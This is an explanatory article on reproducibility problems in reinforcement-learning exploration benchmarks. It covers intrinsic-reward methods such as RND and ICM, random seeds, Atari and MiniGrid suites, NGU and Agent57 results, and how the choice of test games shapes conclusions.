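# Reproducibility problems in reinforcement-learning benchmarks: seeds, environment suites and the sparse-versus-dense reward split

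## What an exploration benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulator. At each step it receives an observation of the environment's current state, picks an action, and gets a number, the reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an ending, such as a death, a solved puzzle or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, typically a neural network that turns observations into action probabilities. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely.

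An exploration benchmark compares how well methods handle one part of this process, finding the reward. Such comparisons are fragile. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) single out an earlier replication effort by Henderson and colleagues, which found that two groups of agents trained with the same code differed significantly in performance because of their random seeds alone.

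### Why random action fails

An agent can learn only from rewards it has received, so it must sometimes try actions that do not look best. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) observe in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that random actions work well when rewards are dense, meaning frequent enough to guide an unskilled agent, but tend to fail when rewards are sparse.

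Suppose an environment offers seven actions and gives a reward only after one particular sequence of ten. An agent that acts at random produces that sequence about once in 282 million attempts (7 to the power of 10). Real tasks have many routes to the goal, but the routes are much longer. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a task from the shooter game Doom with nine rooms and a single reward for finding a vest. From the farthest room, even an optimal policy needs about 350 steps to reach it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of steps apart under optimal play. Until the agent reaches the first reward, every episode returns zero, and the learning algorithm gets no information about which actions are better.

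### Bonuses for exploring

The usual remedy is to add a second reward that the agent computes for itself:

r = r_task + β · r_bonus

Here r_task is the task reward, or extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment. r_bonus is the exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, usually given for reaching unfamiliar states. The weight β sets the balance between the two, and at β = 0 only the base algorithm remains, which is the learning algorithm without the bonus. The methods differ in how they identify unfamiliar states.

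The most direct way is to count. If the agent has visited state s N(s) times, the bonus is 1/√N(s), because statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at that rate. Plain counts break down when states are images, since almost no frame recurs exactly. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their method uses a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible frame. If the model gives a frame probability ρ before seeing it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits that would explain the rise:

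N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a model only tallies frequencies, a frame seen once in the first 100 has a probability of 1/100, which rises to 2/101 when the frame appears again, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of exactly 1. A richer model also raises the pseudo-count of frames that resemble earlier ones without matching them. With Bellemare and colleagues' settings, the bonus is 0.5 at a pseudo-count of zero and about 0.005 at 100.

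Pathak and colleagues reward prediction error instead. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) trains a forward model to predict the features of the next state, φ(s′), from the current features and the action. The bonus is the squared error, (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. The features come from an inverse model trained to infer the action from the states before and after it. Information about foliage moving in the wind does not help infer the action, so the features tend to omit it.

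Exploration bonuses based on prediction error are vulnerable to the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state can get stuck watching a screen of static, which always stays unpredictable. Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids this by using a predictable target. One network, f, has fixed random weights, and a second, f̂, is trained to match its outputs on the observations the agent encounters. The bonus is the remaining error, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², which is low for observations similar to earlier ones and high for unusual ones.

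*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected error equals the variance of an ensemble of networks, a standard measure of uncertainty. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that, for networks of ordinary size, there is no direct way to tell how fast the bonus should fade with repeated visits, because that depends on how the second network learns. Two implementations of RND can therefore give different bonuses for the same experience, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that seemingly small choices in the random network and the optimisation matter.

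*RIDE* (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration; Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) rewards the agent for changing its state. It learns features as ICM does, but the bonus is based on the distance between the features of two successive states, ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′), where N_ep(s′) is the number of visits to the new state within the current episode. The divisor stops the agent from stepping back and forth between two very different states.

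E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses) extends counting within an episode to states that never repeat exactly. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, fit an ellipse to the features of all the states in the episode so far and pay more the further a new state falls outside it:

r_bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), with C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, and the small term λI keeps the matrix invertible. If every state has its own feature, C is a table of visit counts and the bonus reduces to 1/N_ep(s).

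### How long a bonus remembers

Counts, pseudo-counts, ICM and RND measure novelty over the whole of training, so a room that was already familiar in episode 10 still earns little bonus in episode 10,000. E3B starts each episode with an empty memory, so the same room earns a bonus again in the next episode. RIDE's inventors describe it as combining both kinds of novelty, but *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) classes it as episodic only, because the feature distance in its formula does not measure novelty across episodes.

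The 2023 study gives a simple example in which the type of bonus determines whether an agent reliably finds the reward. There are M corridors, one with a reward at the end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so an agent that settles on one has a 1-in-M chance of having picked correctly. If the bonus lasts through training, it shrinks as the agent revisits a corridor, and the agent eventually moves on to the next. On a fixed map of corridors in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, agents reached a mean reward of 0.96 with the lasting bonus and 0.10 with the episodic one. The episodic bonus can do better when the map changes every episode, because visits to a location on one map reveal little about the same location on another.

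### From bonus to score

Benchmarks usually score the task return and leave out the exploration bonus. A high bonus does not guarantee a high score or useful knowledge. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine or skip the inspection. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display of random digits and colours. Over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count bonus skips the inspection, because the display keeps supplying rarer observations. The proof concerns ideal maximisers, and trained agents may fall short of the maximum in helpful ways. A benchmark score reflects the combined effect of the bonus, the base algorithm and the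 environment.

Some experiments measure exploration more directly by withholding the task reward during training. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone, and the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

### The main suites

A suite is a collection of environments that researchers use together as a benchmark. The oldest suite in common use for exploration is the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of Atari 2600 games, shows the agent the screen and turns increases in the score into reward. Burda and colleagues list seven games with sparse rewards as hard to explore: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, became the most prominent of these, and the gains from exploration bonuses on Atari later proved to be concentrated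 in that game.

MiniGrid is a family of small two-dimensional grid worlds with walls, doors, keys and a goal square. The agent sees only part of the grid and has seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking things up. Most tasks build a new layout for every episode. In DoorKey, one of the tasks in *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward is zero for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for success. An agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps earns 0.55.

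Procgen consists of 16 video games that generate their own levels. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, but within a level, the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Exploration research mostly uses Maze, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In the version that *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) describes, the agent sees the whole maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image, has 500 steps, and is rewarded only for reaching the cheese.

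AntMaze and PointMaze move the problem to simulated robotics, where actions are continuous instead of button presses. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. It observes 27 numbers and acts by setting eight joint torques, so it has to learn to walk before it can search. PointMaze replaces the robot with a ball that the agent pushes along two axes, which keeps the navigation problem but makes movement much easier.

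### RLeXplore, a recurring example

Researchers rarely implemented these bonuses on the same base algorithm. The original code for ICM used A3C, that for RND used PPO, and that for RIDE and E3B used IMPALA, so a gap between two published scores may have little to do with the bonuses. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that implements eight bonuses separately from the learning algorithm. The library records each step the agent takes, computes the bonuses for a batch of experience, and then trains any extra networks the bonus needs.

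Four of the eight are ICM, RND, RIDE and E3B. Disagreement measures how much the predictions of several forward models differ. RE3 measures a state's distance to the most similar visited states, using features from a fixed random network. NGU combines an RND term that lasts through training with a count that restarts each episode. The last, PseudoCounts, shares a name with the method of Bellemare and colleagues but works differently. It estimates counts from similar states in the current episode only.

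Yuan and colleagues ran experiments on Super Mario Bros., MiniGrid, Procgen Maze, five Atari games and a U-shaped AntMaze. They tested only ICM, RND and Disagreement on AntMaze, because the learning algorithm they used there trains on scattered pieces of past experience and the episodic bonuses need whole episodes. They did not test on PointMaze.

### What "seed" can mean

A seed is the number a program uses to generate a sequence of random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In an exploration benchmark, "seed" can refer to three separate settings.

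The training seed fixes the random choice of initial network weights, exploratory actions, and stored experiences for each update in one training run. "Five seeds" in a paper normally means five such runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short function that seeds the random number generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch with a single number. An environment with its own generator must be seeded separately.

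A seed also controls randomness inside the game. In Atari, for example, a setting called sticky actions repeats the agent's previous action with a fixed probability, usually 0.25, and a seed determines when that happens.

The level seed is the number a generator uses to build one particular maze or grid. In their 2022 paper, Henaff and colleagues treat it as the "context" of a contextual Markov decision process, the formal name for a task whose level varies between episodes. Confusing the level seed with the training seed makes evidence look stronger than it is. One of RLeXplore's comparisons used 200 Procgen mazes but only three training seeds, so there were only three independent runs for judging how much results vary from one training run to the next.

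Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness matters in the Atari game Breakout. They gave each source its own random number generator, let one source vary at a time, and trained five agents per condition for 20 million steps.

| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
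| Choice of stored experiences | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |

Tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor grew into a spread of 12%, because an agent that acts slightly differently also collects different experience to learn from. The ranking is uncertain because each row has only five runs, and the difference in spread between initial weights and exploratory actions was not statistically significant. The sticky-actions row also comes from a harder game, as its low mean shows.

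### What counts as reproducing a result

Someone who doubts a published result might ask whether the same code gives the same number, whether an independent reimplementation agrees, or whether the gain holds in other environments. Researchers use inconsistent terms for these questions, so it is safer to ask the question in full. Nagarajan and colleagues call exact repetition "replicability". Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use that word for nearly the opposite case, in which a different team writes its own code. A report on a major conference's reproducibility programme, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), classifies reimplementation as "robust".

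Fixing the seeds is not enough to guarantee the same number. Nagarajan and colleagues ran one fully deterministic program on two machines with different graphics processors, operating systems and library versions. Each machine reproduced its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed. An exact match helps track down errors, but it is weak evidence for a method because a lucky run repeats as exactly as a typical one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore sets a looser standard than identical output: a traceable experiment, a measured variance, and conclusions that do not depend on one hidden seed.

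A reimplementation tests whether the published description is enough to reproduce the result, and descriptions can contain errors. Yuan and colleagues print the E3B formula without the matrix inverse, so code that followed it as printed would give the agent larger bonuses for more familiar states. Two implementations can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the bonus. On a 16-by-16 DoorKey task, RND had a return of zero in an earlier implementation and a mean return of 0.6 in RLeXplore, but the base algorithm had also changed.

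Anyone choosing a method most needs to know whether its gains carry over to other environments, but this gets little study. Of the 101 papers on scientific rigour that Raff and colleagues reviewed, 4% dealt mainly with applying the original code to new data. In RLeXplore's Atari experiments, adding E3B raised the mean score over three training seeds from 942 to 8,691 in Seaquest but cut it from 1,060 to 503 in Gravitar.

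## Choosing the test environments

For several years, researchers judged exploration methods mainly by their scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trace the rise in these scores in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. An agent using pseudo-counts scored 6,600 points in 2016. In 2018, RND and another method scored about 14,000, enough to finish the first level. In 2019, Go-Explore, which saves promising game positions and returns to them, reached 400,000.

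The agents differed in much besides their exploration method. The pseudo-count agent trained on 100 million frames and the RND agent on 1.97 billion. The agents also used different learning algorithms, and only some played with sticky actions. Nobody could tell from the scores how much of the rise came from better exploration, or whether any of it would carry over to another game.

### One learning algorithm, six ways to explore

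Taïga and colleagues held the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the exploration method. Their base algorithm was a version of Rainbow, which builds on the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN learned to play many Atari games from the screen by estimating the long-run value of each action. Unlike DQN, their version of Rainbow learns from several steps of reward at a time, predicts the whole spread of possible returns instead of the average, and replays stored experiences more often when its predictions about them were badly wrong.

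The study tested six exploration methods with Rainbow. One was epsilon-greedy exploration alone, and four added a bonus to it: ICM, RND, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and the neural network PixelCNN. The sixth, NoisyNets, instead adds random noise to the network's weights, which varies how the agent ranks actions. Each method had five runs per game, with 200 million frames per run and sticky actions.

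The bonuses were tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary. The search ranged from 8 settings for CTS to 54 for ICM, while NoisyNets kept its published settings. The table gives mean final scores on the seven games that a 2016 classification lists as hard to explore with sparse rewards, followed by four easier games.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
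| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 | −15.7 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
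| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 17,287 | 18,773 | 42,993 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 5,434 | 4,604 | 6,499 | 6,416 | 6,016 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, agents using the RND, CTS and PixelCNN bonuses all scored about six times as much as epsilon-greedy or more. But with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of data, CTS, the oldest of the bonuses, scored within 4% of RND, so two years of newer bonuses had brought almost no improvement.

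On the other six hard games, no bonus clearly beat epsilon-greedy. In Gravitar, epsilon-greedy beat the best bonus by 39%. Two of the six games could not have separated the methods. In Freeway, every agent had already reached about 32 points after 10 million frames and had almost no room to improve, and in Pitfall! no agent ever averaged more than zero. A benchmark of "seven hard games" can therefore contain fewer than seven useful tests.

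The methods scored very differently on Private Eye, but which one led depended on when training stopped. PixelCNN led epsilon-greedy by 26,765 to 12,285 after 100 million frames, but trailed it by 12,211 to 26,039 after 200 million. With five runs and swings that large, neither result is much evidence of which method explores better.

The four easier games and Freeway make up the original Atari training set, which the suite's creators set aside for tuning. On these games, Taïga and colleagues conclude that CTS did worse than epsilon-greedy everywhere except Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched it. In their final scores, however, RND was 26% below epsilon-greedy in Seaquest and 23% below in Space Invaders, but 11% above in Beam Rider. NoisyNets more than doubled the epsilon-greedy score in Asterix and Space Invaders. Testing only on Montezuma's Revenge would have placed NoisyNets behind every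 bonus.

### All 60 games

The full suite makes the pattern clearer. The raw scores after 200 million frames allow a simple count of the games in which each method finished above epsilon-greedy:

| Method | Games above epsilon-greedy, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| NoisyNets | 44 |
| RND | 25 |
| PixelCNN | 24 |
| ICM | 22 |
| CTS | 18 |

The count is crude because it treats a one-point lead the same as a lead of thousands. Still, a bonus that made no difference would finish ahead about half the time. RND and PixelCNN are close to that, and CTS seems to hurt scores.

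Some of the losses were very large. RND scored 2,675 in Chopper Command against epsilon-greedy's 12,578, ICM scored 32 in Enduro against 2,153, and CTS scored zero in Elevator Action against 75,946. There were also large gains. CTS won at Tennis by 23 points on average, while epsilon-greedy roughly drew. Taïga and colleagues conclude that the bonuses help in a few games, hurt by a similar amount in others, and are no more helpful in the hard games than in the rest.

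They also report that performance on Montezuma's Revenge is anticorrelated with performance across the suite. That claim rests heavily on NoisyNets, which did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge but well across the suite. Among the four bonuses alone, RND had both the best Montezuma's Revenge score and the most games in which it beat epsilon-greedy. The safer conclusion is that a high score on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor guide to performance on the rest of the suite.

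### Retuning and longer training

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have caused the trouble, because tuning on a game that demands so much exploration could select a bonus too strong for other games. To check, Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout, then reran the whole suite. CTS's advantage over epsilon-greedy in Seaquest grew from 120% to 140%, measured by the area under the learning curve. Neither bonus did better on easy games outside the new tuning set.

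In the new search, the best bonus weight β fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001 for CTS and stayed at 0.00005 for RND. Each was the smallest value tried for its method, so an even weaker bonus might have worked better on these games. That would hardly be evidence for the bonuses, since an agent becomes a plain epsilon-greedy agent as its bonus approaches zero.

The retuning strengthens one result. Both bonuses still beat epsilon-greedy by a wide margin in Montezuma's Revenge. The weight for CTS was chosen entirely on other games, so its gain there did not come from tuning on the test game.

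More data did not change the result either. Taïga and colleagues extended training to one billion frames on the hard games and the original training set. Scores kept rising on the easier games, but on the hard ones they mostly levelled off, and some fell. According to the abstract, no method benefited on the hard games, but the text makes an exception for RND in Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the bonus eventually fades and leaves the agent without an effective way to explore. They kept the bonus settings chosen for 200 million frames and accept that tuning for the longer run would probably have helped.

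### Why the gains might not have spread

Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the historical progress came from better learning algorithms. These games were classified as hard in 2016 because DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration could not learn to play them well, but Rainbow with the same exploration often can. In an earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), they suggest that the newer algorithms are better at credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

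Taïga and colleagues suggest a more specific possible explanation, which is Rainbow's replay memory. If an agent stumbles on a rare reward once, Rainbow can replay that moment many times, so the agent learns from it without needing a bonus to lead it back. This would make a bonus partly redundant wherever random action occasionally finds the reward. Replay would not help where random action never finds it, which is nearly the case in Montezuma's Revenge. The explanation fits the scores, and running the same bonuses with ordinary replay would test it.

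Defenders of RND can fairly object that the comparison tested only its bonus, not the whole published system. Taïga and colleagues note in the 2019 version that their implementation left out other techniques from the original paper that were critical to RND's final score. They answer that those techniques might have helped the other bonuses too, which is plausible, but they left that question to future work.

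An exploration bonus is arguably a specialist tool that nobody needs in Pong, which is a reasonable defence of the losses on easy games. But the bonuses also did not help in Gravitar, Solaris and Venture, where exploration was supposed to be the problem. Nor does this defence help someone with a new task who does not know beforehand whether exploration will be the difficulty.

### A simpler method, and a different balance of wins

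*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) cites an earlier conference version of these results and gives a more favourable account of bonuses on hard games. Its own method, εz-greedy, differs from ε-greedy only in that an exploring agent picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/n².

Repeating an action matters because independent random moves mostly cancel out. An agent choosing at random among four directions moves the same way ten steps in a row about once in 262,000 attempts. εz-greedy repeats about 6% of its exploratory actions for ten steps or more, and about 0.6% for a hundred or more.

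Dabney and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games without sticky actions. They trained Rainbow for 200 million frames and R2D2 for 30 billion. R2D2 is a larger agent with a memory, and it learns from hundreds of copies of the game running in parallel. Their scores are human-normalised, with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. The human gap measures how far the agent falls short of human level on average, with no credit for exceeding it, so lower is better.

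| Base algorithm | Exploration added | Human gap | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | None | 13.9% | 203% | 882% |
| Rainbow | Epsilon-greedy | 14.3% | 226% | 916% |
| Rainbow | εz-greedy | 13.0% | 230% | 934% |
| Rainbow | CTS bonus | 15.0% | 173% | 667% |
| R2D2 | None | 10.2% | 1,644% | 3,955% |
| R2D2 | εz-greedy | 7.7% | 1,777% | 4,016% |
| R2D2 | RND bonus | 15.1% | 1,114% | 4,217% |

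On the hard games, Dabney and colleagues found that the bonuses often beat εz-greedy, with exceptions such as Private Eye. On the rest of the suite, the bonuses lowered scores substantially. RND gave R2D2 its highest mean score but its lowest median, because a few very high scores can raise the mean even when the agent does worse on most games. Whether RND appeared to help or hurt R2D2 would therefore depend on which of the two a researcher reported.

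This only partly contradicts Taïga and colleagues, since both groups found that bonuses hurt performance on ordinary games. They disagree about hard games, but Dabney and colleagues tuned their bonuses specifically for those games, used no sticky actions, and gave R2D2 150 times as much data. Their Rainbow baseline already included NoisyNets. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

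εz-greedy has its own favourable environments. In DeepSea, a small grid where only one sequence of moves reaches the reward, it did far better than epsilon-greedy. Then Dabney and colleagues scrambled the controls, so that the same button meant different moves in different cells. Repeating a button no longer carried the agent in a consistent direction, and the advantage disappeared. The size of the grid and the rarity of the reward had not changed.

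### What NGU and Agent57 showed

The strongest evidence that bonuses can help on more than one hard game comes from NGU, which pairs RND with an episodic bonus. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (*Never Give Up*, 2020) built NGU on a variant of R2D2 and trained both for 35 billion frames, with three runs per game. NGU learns 32 policies in one network, each with a different bonus weight. The benchmark score comes from the policy with a weight of zero, so the bonus affects the score only through what the network learns in training.

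| Game | Base agent | NGU |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 100,000 |
| Gravitar | 13,300 | 14,100 |
| Solaris | 6,000 | 4,900 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 1,700 |

According to the abstract, NGU doubled the base agent's performance on the hard games. NGU scored much higher than the base agent in three of the six games, about the same in Gravitar, and lower in the other two. It was also the first method to score above zero in Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

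Even within NGU, the effect of the RND term depended on the game. In a version with a single policy, adding it raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 3,000 to 8,700 but cut it in Pitfall! from 15,200 to 9,400. Badia and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. Many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, so a new room earns little extra bonus, while the on-screen timer keeps making familiar rooms look new. RND agents also tend to keep interacting with hazards, which are common in Pitfall!.

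Across all 57 games, NGU's median score was 1,354% of human level in the paper's text (1,344% in the abstract), compared with 1,452% for its base agent and 1,921% for the original R2D2. It beat the human benchmark in 51 games. NGU's results counter the narrower claim that bonuses help only in Montezuma's Revenge, at least with 175 times the data of the main Rainbow experiments. NGU still did worse than its base agent elsewhere, scoring 533 against 838 in Breakout.

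In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent NGU's bonus from hurting performance in some games. They added a controller that chooses one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode, based on which have recently earned the highest task return. The policies differ in their bonus weight and in how much they value distant rewards, so the controller can switch to one that mostly ignores the bonus if it hurts performance. The new agent also had separate networks for the task reward and the bonus, and learned from longer stretches of play.

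Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, but its controller accounts for much of this even without an exploration bonus. Badia and colleagues also added the controller to R2D2, which has no such bonus, so it could adjust only how much the agent valued distant rewards.

| Agent | Uses a bonus | Games above human | Median, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | Yes | 57 | 1,933 |
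| R2D2 with controller | No | 54 | 2,358 |
| NGU | Yes | 51 | 1,360 |
| R2D2 | No | 52 | 1,935 |
| MuZero | No | 51 | 2,382 |

Agent57 does best if the aim is to reach human level in every game. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, has a slightly higher median score, even though it did no better than random play in Venture. Agent57 reached human level in three more games than R2D2 with the controller. That difference is a reasonable rough estimate of how many games the bonus added, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

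Agent57 also needed a lot of play. It passed human level in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion in Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 in Alien after one billion frames and about 252,900 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, reached about 41,000 in the same game after 200 million frames. Results from a 90-billion-frame run are weak evidence when choosing a method for a run hundreds of times shorter.

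### Picking a subset

Most research groups cannot afford to test on the full suite of 57 Atari games. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimate in *Atari-5* that renting the computing for one run over all 57 games costs $10,670 to $35,759 for Rainbow and $30,673 to $110,352 for Agent57. Of the 17 algorithms with full results on a site that tracked such scores, only one came from outside Google or DeepMind. Groups that cannot afford the full suite test on a few games, and their choice of games can change which algorithm scores best.

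The problem extends beyond exploration bonuses. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five runs per game. The ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another, even though Rainbow is DQN with a set of improvements. Castro reported interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals, but these intervals do not account for the choice of games because they are computed over runs of the games already chosen.

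Aitchison and colleagues propose selecting test games statistically instead of leaving the choice to the researcher. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 games, and put them on a logarithmic scale so that games with huge scores would not dominate. Then they tried every combination of five games and used linear regression to find the combination that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the whole suite. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. A weighted combination of those five scores is typically within about 10% of the true median and explains 98.4% of the variation between algorithms. The seven games in the original DQN paper explain 75.6%, less than Name This Game explains by itself.

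Aitchison and colleagues also tried the method on a later paper that compared four algorithms. The estimated medians were off by 19% on average, all in the same direction, and two algorithms swapped places in the ranking, but the paper's main conclusion still held. They therefore advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with each other, not with medians from the full suite.

Aitchison and colleagues acknowledge that Atari-5 predicts scores on the hard exploration games poorly, which is a serious gap for exploration research. Many algorithms score no better than random play in those games, so the scores are weak predictors of an algorithm's median, and a search for good predictors leaves those games out. They also prove that no subset score can register every improvement, because an algorithm might improve only in a game left out.

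In the Rainbow experiments, RND finished above epsilon-greedy in two of the Atari-5 games, Phoenix and Q\*bert, and below it in the other three. Testing on those five games alone would have missed RND's one large gain, in Montezuma's Revenge. Aitchison and colleagues recommend using Atari-5 to measure general performance and reporting the hard games individually beside it. That seems right, provided the researcher picks the hard games before seeing the results.

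### Separate games for tuning and for testing

Using a subset of games raises a further problem if researchers tune on the same games they use for the final comparison. If they adjust a bonus until it works in a game, its score there shows how well it can be made to work in that game, but is weak evidence of how it will perform in games it wasn't tuned for.

The remedy that came with the Atari suite was to tune on a few games and test on the others. Exploration researchers tuned on Montezuma's Revenge and tested on the other hard games, but their headline result was usually still the one on Montezuma's Revenge. NGU has the same weakness, because Badia and colleagues chose several of its settings by looking at Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, two of the three games where it gained most. The gain in Private Eye is less affected by this problem, although Private Eye was among the eight games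 they used to study later design choices.

Castro reports that separate tuning games have become less common and recommends bringing them back and comparing algorithms only on the test games. Castro would also put less weight on averages and more on individual games, checking where the gains occur, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gains persist when the settings change. This is especially useful for evaluating a bonus, because an average over 60 games can hide both a sixfold gain and a collapse to zero.

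Atari-5 comes with tuning sets that share no games with it. The smaller one contains Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge. None of these is a sparse-reward game, so an exploration bonus tuned on them may be too weak for sparse-reward games. An exploration study needs at least one hard-exploration game for tuning and another for testing. For example, it could tune on a mixture that includes Private Eye and keep Montezuma's Revenge for the test.

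### Which environments recent papers use

Recent exploration papers use test environments well beyond Atari. A handful from 2026 illustrates the range but is too small a sample to show which suites are most common.

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns how strong the exploration bonus should be in each state, and reports faster and steadier learning on sparse-reward MiniGrid tasks. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) uses Craftax, a large survival game that draws on NetHack, with five runs of a billion steps. Its method, RePPO, has no exploration bonus but performed about as well as versions of PPO and RND that had one. The two papers share a goal, but their scores don't show which method is better because they come from different suites.

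Other researchers build an environment to isolate one effect. Viteri and colleagues proved their result about count bonuses in the alarm environment, which has only four possible observations. They show in the same setting that bonuses for surprising observations also favour the random display, even though watching it teaches the agent nothing about the alarm. Such an environment can show that a bonus fails in principle, but not how often it fails in larger tasks.

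A purpose-built task can also be one in which an exploration bonus has no effect on which policies are best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the TinyReproduce task, in which getting through more of a sequence of k tokens brings both more task reward and more observations. Any non-negative bonus computed from those observations therefore encourages progress that the task already rewards. The paper proves that adding such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged when rewards are dense. The same holds when the reward comes only at the end, as long as the discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, is greater than (k − 1)/k. With ten tokens, γ must exceed 0.9, and the experiments used 0.99. A bonus might still change how fast an agent learns the task.

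### Does a gain on MiniGrid predict a gain on Atari?

MiniGrid needs far less compute than Atari, so it would be convenient if success on MiniGrid predicted success on Atari. No study seems to have tested this directly for exploration bonuses. The closest support comes from Castro, who cites a 2021 study in which he and Johan Obando-Ceron argued that well-designed experiments on small environments can yield insights that carry over to the full Atari suite. But they examined the components of Rainbow, and a finding about learning algorithms may not hold for bonuses.

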